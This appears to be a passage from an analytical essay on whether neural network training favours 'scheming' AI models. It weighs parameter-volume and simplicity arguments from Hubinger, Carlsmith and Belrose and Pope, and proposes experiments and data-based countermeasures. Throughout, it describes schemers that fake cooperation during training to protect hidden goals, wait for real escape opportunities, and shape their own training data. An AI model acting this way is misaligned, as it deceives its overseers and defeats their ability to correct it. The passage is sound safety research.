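The same freedom may weaken the motive to scheme. Carlsmith reports an objection from Katja Grace that a goal with no effect on behavior might "float around" during training. A model that cooperates with training to protect its current goal gains little if that goal will drift anyway. The goal can drift in the same directions that give schemers their extra volume, so a large volume advantage undermines this reason for scheming. The motive could survive if schemers with different goals cooperated, or if the model didn't mind its goal changing.

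### What the extra reasoning costs

A schemer also has to work out that it should play along, and this reasoning has to succeed on every training input where its real goal might otherwise affect its answer. Let r be the number of weights that the reasoning constrains and that an aligned model could leave free. Ignoring the constants,

log odds of scheming ≈ log N + ½(k − r) · log n + n · ΔL

where ΔL is the aligned model's loss minus the schemer's. These are some illustrative sizes at 10¹³ tokens:

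| Difference between the models | Change in the log odds of scheming |
|---|---|
| A million separate goals | +14 |
| 100 goal weights left free | +1,500 |
| 100 more weights constrained by reasoning | −1,500 |
| The schemer loses 1 nat on one token in a billion | −10,000 |

Hubinger expects r to be small. He argues that a schemer needs more computation but not more parameters, because both kinds of model already understand the world and can plan. A schemer uses those abilities to work out what training rewards, and the result exists only in its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. Carlsmith is less sure, and thinks this reasoning might need parameters of its own, especially if the model is a messy mixture of habits rather than a planner that stores its goal separately.

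Extra computation can still hurt performance, because steps spent on scheming can't improve the model's answers. ΔL measures this effect, and the last line of the table shows how small a difference in loss would matter. If the model has computation to spare, ΔL could be zero.

Abilities that a schemer needs only after training may add nothing to λ. For example, a schemer has to recognize a real opportunity in order to defect successfully, but during training the part that detects opportunities only has to stay inactive. A wide range of weights can keep it inactive, as with a ReLU unit that is off for every training example.

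A working detector is still improbable under the prior. If 1,000 weights each had to fall within a particular 1% of the prior, the log odds of scheming would drop by about 4,600. This penalty is part of the constants, so it doesn't grow with the amount of data, and comparing learning coefficients alone would miss it.

### Hubinger and Carlsmith on simplicity

Hubinger compares the simplest goal that each kind of model could have. A model like Christ has to contain the whole training objective. A model like Luther needs a pointer that picks out the right objective in every test, while a schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal. As the training objective becomes more complex, so do the first two goals, but the third does not, so he expects training to favor schemers eventually. In terms of volume, this means that k grows with the objective's complexity while r stays about the same.

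He accepts that schemers are slower, but doubts that favoring fast algorithms would be practical. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalized worst. Overall, his best guess in the talk is that training favors deceptive models by default.

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the difference may be very small. He estimates that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most a million to represent a concept like honesty. This assumes that such concepts take up no more than 1% of the model and that it represents at least 10,000 of them. A schemer would still need those million parameters, because it must represent honesty in order to imitate it, so it can save only on the parameters that make a concept its goal.

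To estimate that saving, he imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. A label for one of them needs about 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

If the data constrained all 50 parameters, however, those parameters would still shift the log odds by about 750 nats at 10¹³ tokens. A loss gap of 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token would cancel that shift. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of the extra reasoning substantially outweigh the benefits of a simpler goal, though he allows that those disadvantages might be too small to matter among other influences on training.

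He also doubts what the simplicity argument predicts. If training strongly preferred simple goals, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, just because that goal was the simplest to represent. With free weights, by contrast, the data wouldn't select a particular goal, so the goal would depend on how those weights were distributed before training. After pretraining, that distribution might well favor familiar concepts.

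Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods. He gives the simplicity arguments little independent weight. He gives more weight to the possibility that scheming might be a good strategy for a wide range of goals, and that training could arrive at one of them in several ways.

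### Belrose and Pope on counting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this style of argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply it to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit those examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers on other inputs. If we judged by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail to generalize, but it does generalize.

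Volume avoids this mistake because it counts weight settings instead of functions. A simple function that leaves many weights free has far more settings than a complicated one. Hubinger made a similar reply, using the example of fitting points on a line. There are many ways to memorize the points, but there are also many ways to draw the line, because a short program for the line can carry any amount of irrelevant code and every variant counts. He said his arguments had always been about such implementations, not functions.

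Belrose and Pope object more generally to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor one. The probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with the puzzle of drawing a random chord across a circle, which has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

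Parameter volume partly answers this objection, since the initialization distribution specifies how to draw the weights, but training may not preserve the resulting proportions. In the discussion of the essay, one participant proposed using this distribution and added that the result would no longer be a counting argument. Hubinger was also happy to reason about parameter space, but thought that nobody understood it well enough to do so effectively. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a quantity that neither side has measured, although both would accept it.

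A later commenter defended the essay with an experiment on a video game. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although many strange rules would still have fitted the data. Another commenter replied that such agents can't scheme. The experiment shows that a little data can rule out a shortcut, but a capable schemer would also go for the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't rule out a schemer.

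Belrose and Pope also doubt that models will have a separate place for a goal. They think a goal is only a description people apply to a network's many habits. If so, k has no clear meaning.

Belrose and Pope give two reasons to expect training to disfavor scheming. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which fits Pope's earlier argument about short parallel circuits. The second is that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs of an opportunity. If those signs never appear in training, this bias would affect the schemer's prior volume but not λ. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

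### What a measured ranking could settle

The most useful test would compare k and r. Researchers could train one network to reason from an unrelated goal to the required answers and another to aim at those answers directly, then estimate the learning coefficient λ for both at equal loss. A lower coefficient for the first network would support Hubinger's view that leaving the goal free reduces complexity more than the extra reasoning adds to it, while a higher one would strengthen Carlsmith's doubts about the reasoning.

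However, the training used to create the first network could distort the result. Like the poisoned image classifiers, that network would have to meet an extra requirement, which could constrain weights that would be free in a naturally arising schemer.

Hubinger's premise about free goals is easier to test in principle. Researchers could change the weights that encode a model's goal and see whether its outputs on training inputs stay the same, but they would first have to locate the goal. If they repeatedly failed to find one in capable models, that would be some evidence for Belrose and Pope's view, although the search methods might be at fault.

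Carlsmith's figure of 50 parameters is too small to measure for now. It corresponds to a learning coefficient gap of 25, far smaller than the likely sampling errors for a large model. A ranking also wouldn't test his claim that the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goals, unless someone measured the loss gap as precisely as the coefficient gap.

Half of Hubinger's case considers the possibility that the outcome depends on the path training takes, so it doesn't rely on the final volumes. A model might begin with goals that only roughly match what its developers want. Correcting them could take many small steps, each with little benefit, whereas making them long-term would be a single short change, after which the model would use everything it knows about training to perform well. If this is right, training could reach a scheming region first even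 if an aligned region were much larger.

### A simple model can have bad goals

Levine's warning about shortcuts applies to goals too, because the definition of λ doesn't refer to them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a case in which the simpler solution is misaligned. Human values involve many rules and exceptions, so a rough heuristic that satisfies most training examples could have a much lower λ than the intended behavior.

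Suppose the heuristic has a coefficient λ lower by 1,000 and a loss higher by 10⁻⁶ nats per token than the intended behavior. The heuristic would be more probable up to about 24 billion tokens, and the intended behavior would be more probable after that. More data would not help in this way against a schemer with exactly equal loss and a lower λ, because its advantage would keep growing as long as the new data were of the same kind.

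New kinds of data can reverse a ranking. Suppose an aligned model keeps a copy of every rule it values, separate from its general knowledge, and each copy constrains ten weights only if the training data test that rule. Suppose a schemer's reasoning constrains 300 weights whichever rules the data test. If the data test ten rules, the aligned model's goal adds 50 to λ and the schemer's reasoning adds 150. If the data test fifty rules, the aligned model's goal adds 250 and the schemer's reasoning still adds 150.

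This requires inputs that test new rules. Changing only how often existing inputs appear leaves the true λ of an exact solution unchanged, as in the bracket task. A ranking measured on pretraining data may also not apply to fine-tuning, and a ranking measured on either dataset doesn't show how a model will behave in situations absent from both.

### Shaping structure through data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose deliberately using the link between training data and a model's internal structure. They point out that most alignment methods already work by changing the data a model learns from, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. But developers can't predict what these changes do inside the network, and further training can easily undo current safety fine-tuning.

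Their proposal has two parts. Interpretability, or "learning to read", means identifying the structures inside a model and connecting them to a theory of how it generalizes. Patterning, or "learning to write", means choosing training data to produce a desired structure, as Wang and Murfet later did on a small scale in the bracket task.

To favor aligned models by volume, developers would look for training data that increase a schemer's λ or loss more than an aligned model's. Carlsmith suggests some measures that might do this, though he doesn't frame them as changes in volume. Time pressure could make a schemer's extra reasoning hurt its performance more. Making real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps could have a similar effect, since the schemer would have to reason more carefully about each one. It would also have to keep its scheming from affecting its output on more training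 inputs, which would narrow the range of weights that work.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that existing trial-and-error methods may be enough. They respond with the example of steam engines, which engineers improved by trial and error until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and safety required a theory of heat. They also concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. Their paper argues for a research program and doesn't show that anyone can choose a model's values this way.

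Scheming would be an especially hard case for patterning. Wang and Murfet already had networks that followed each rule, but developers would need a scheming model to measure, and they might not know when they had one. In reinforcement learning, a schemer might also use its actions to influence the data meant to remove it.
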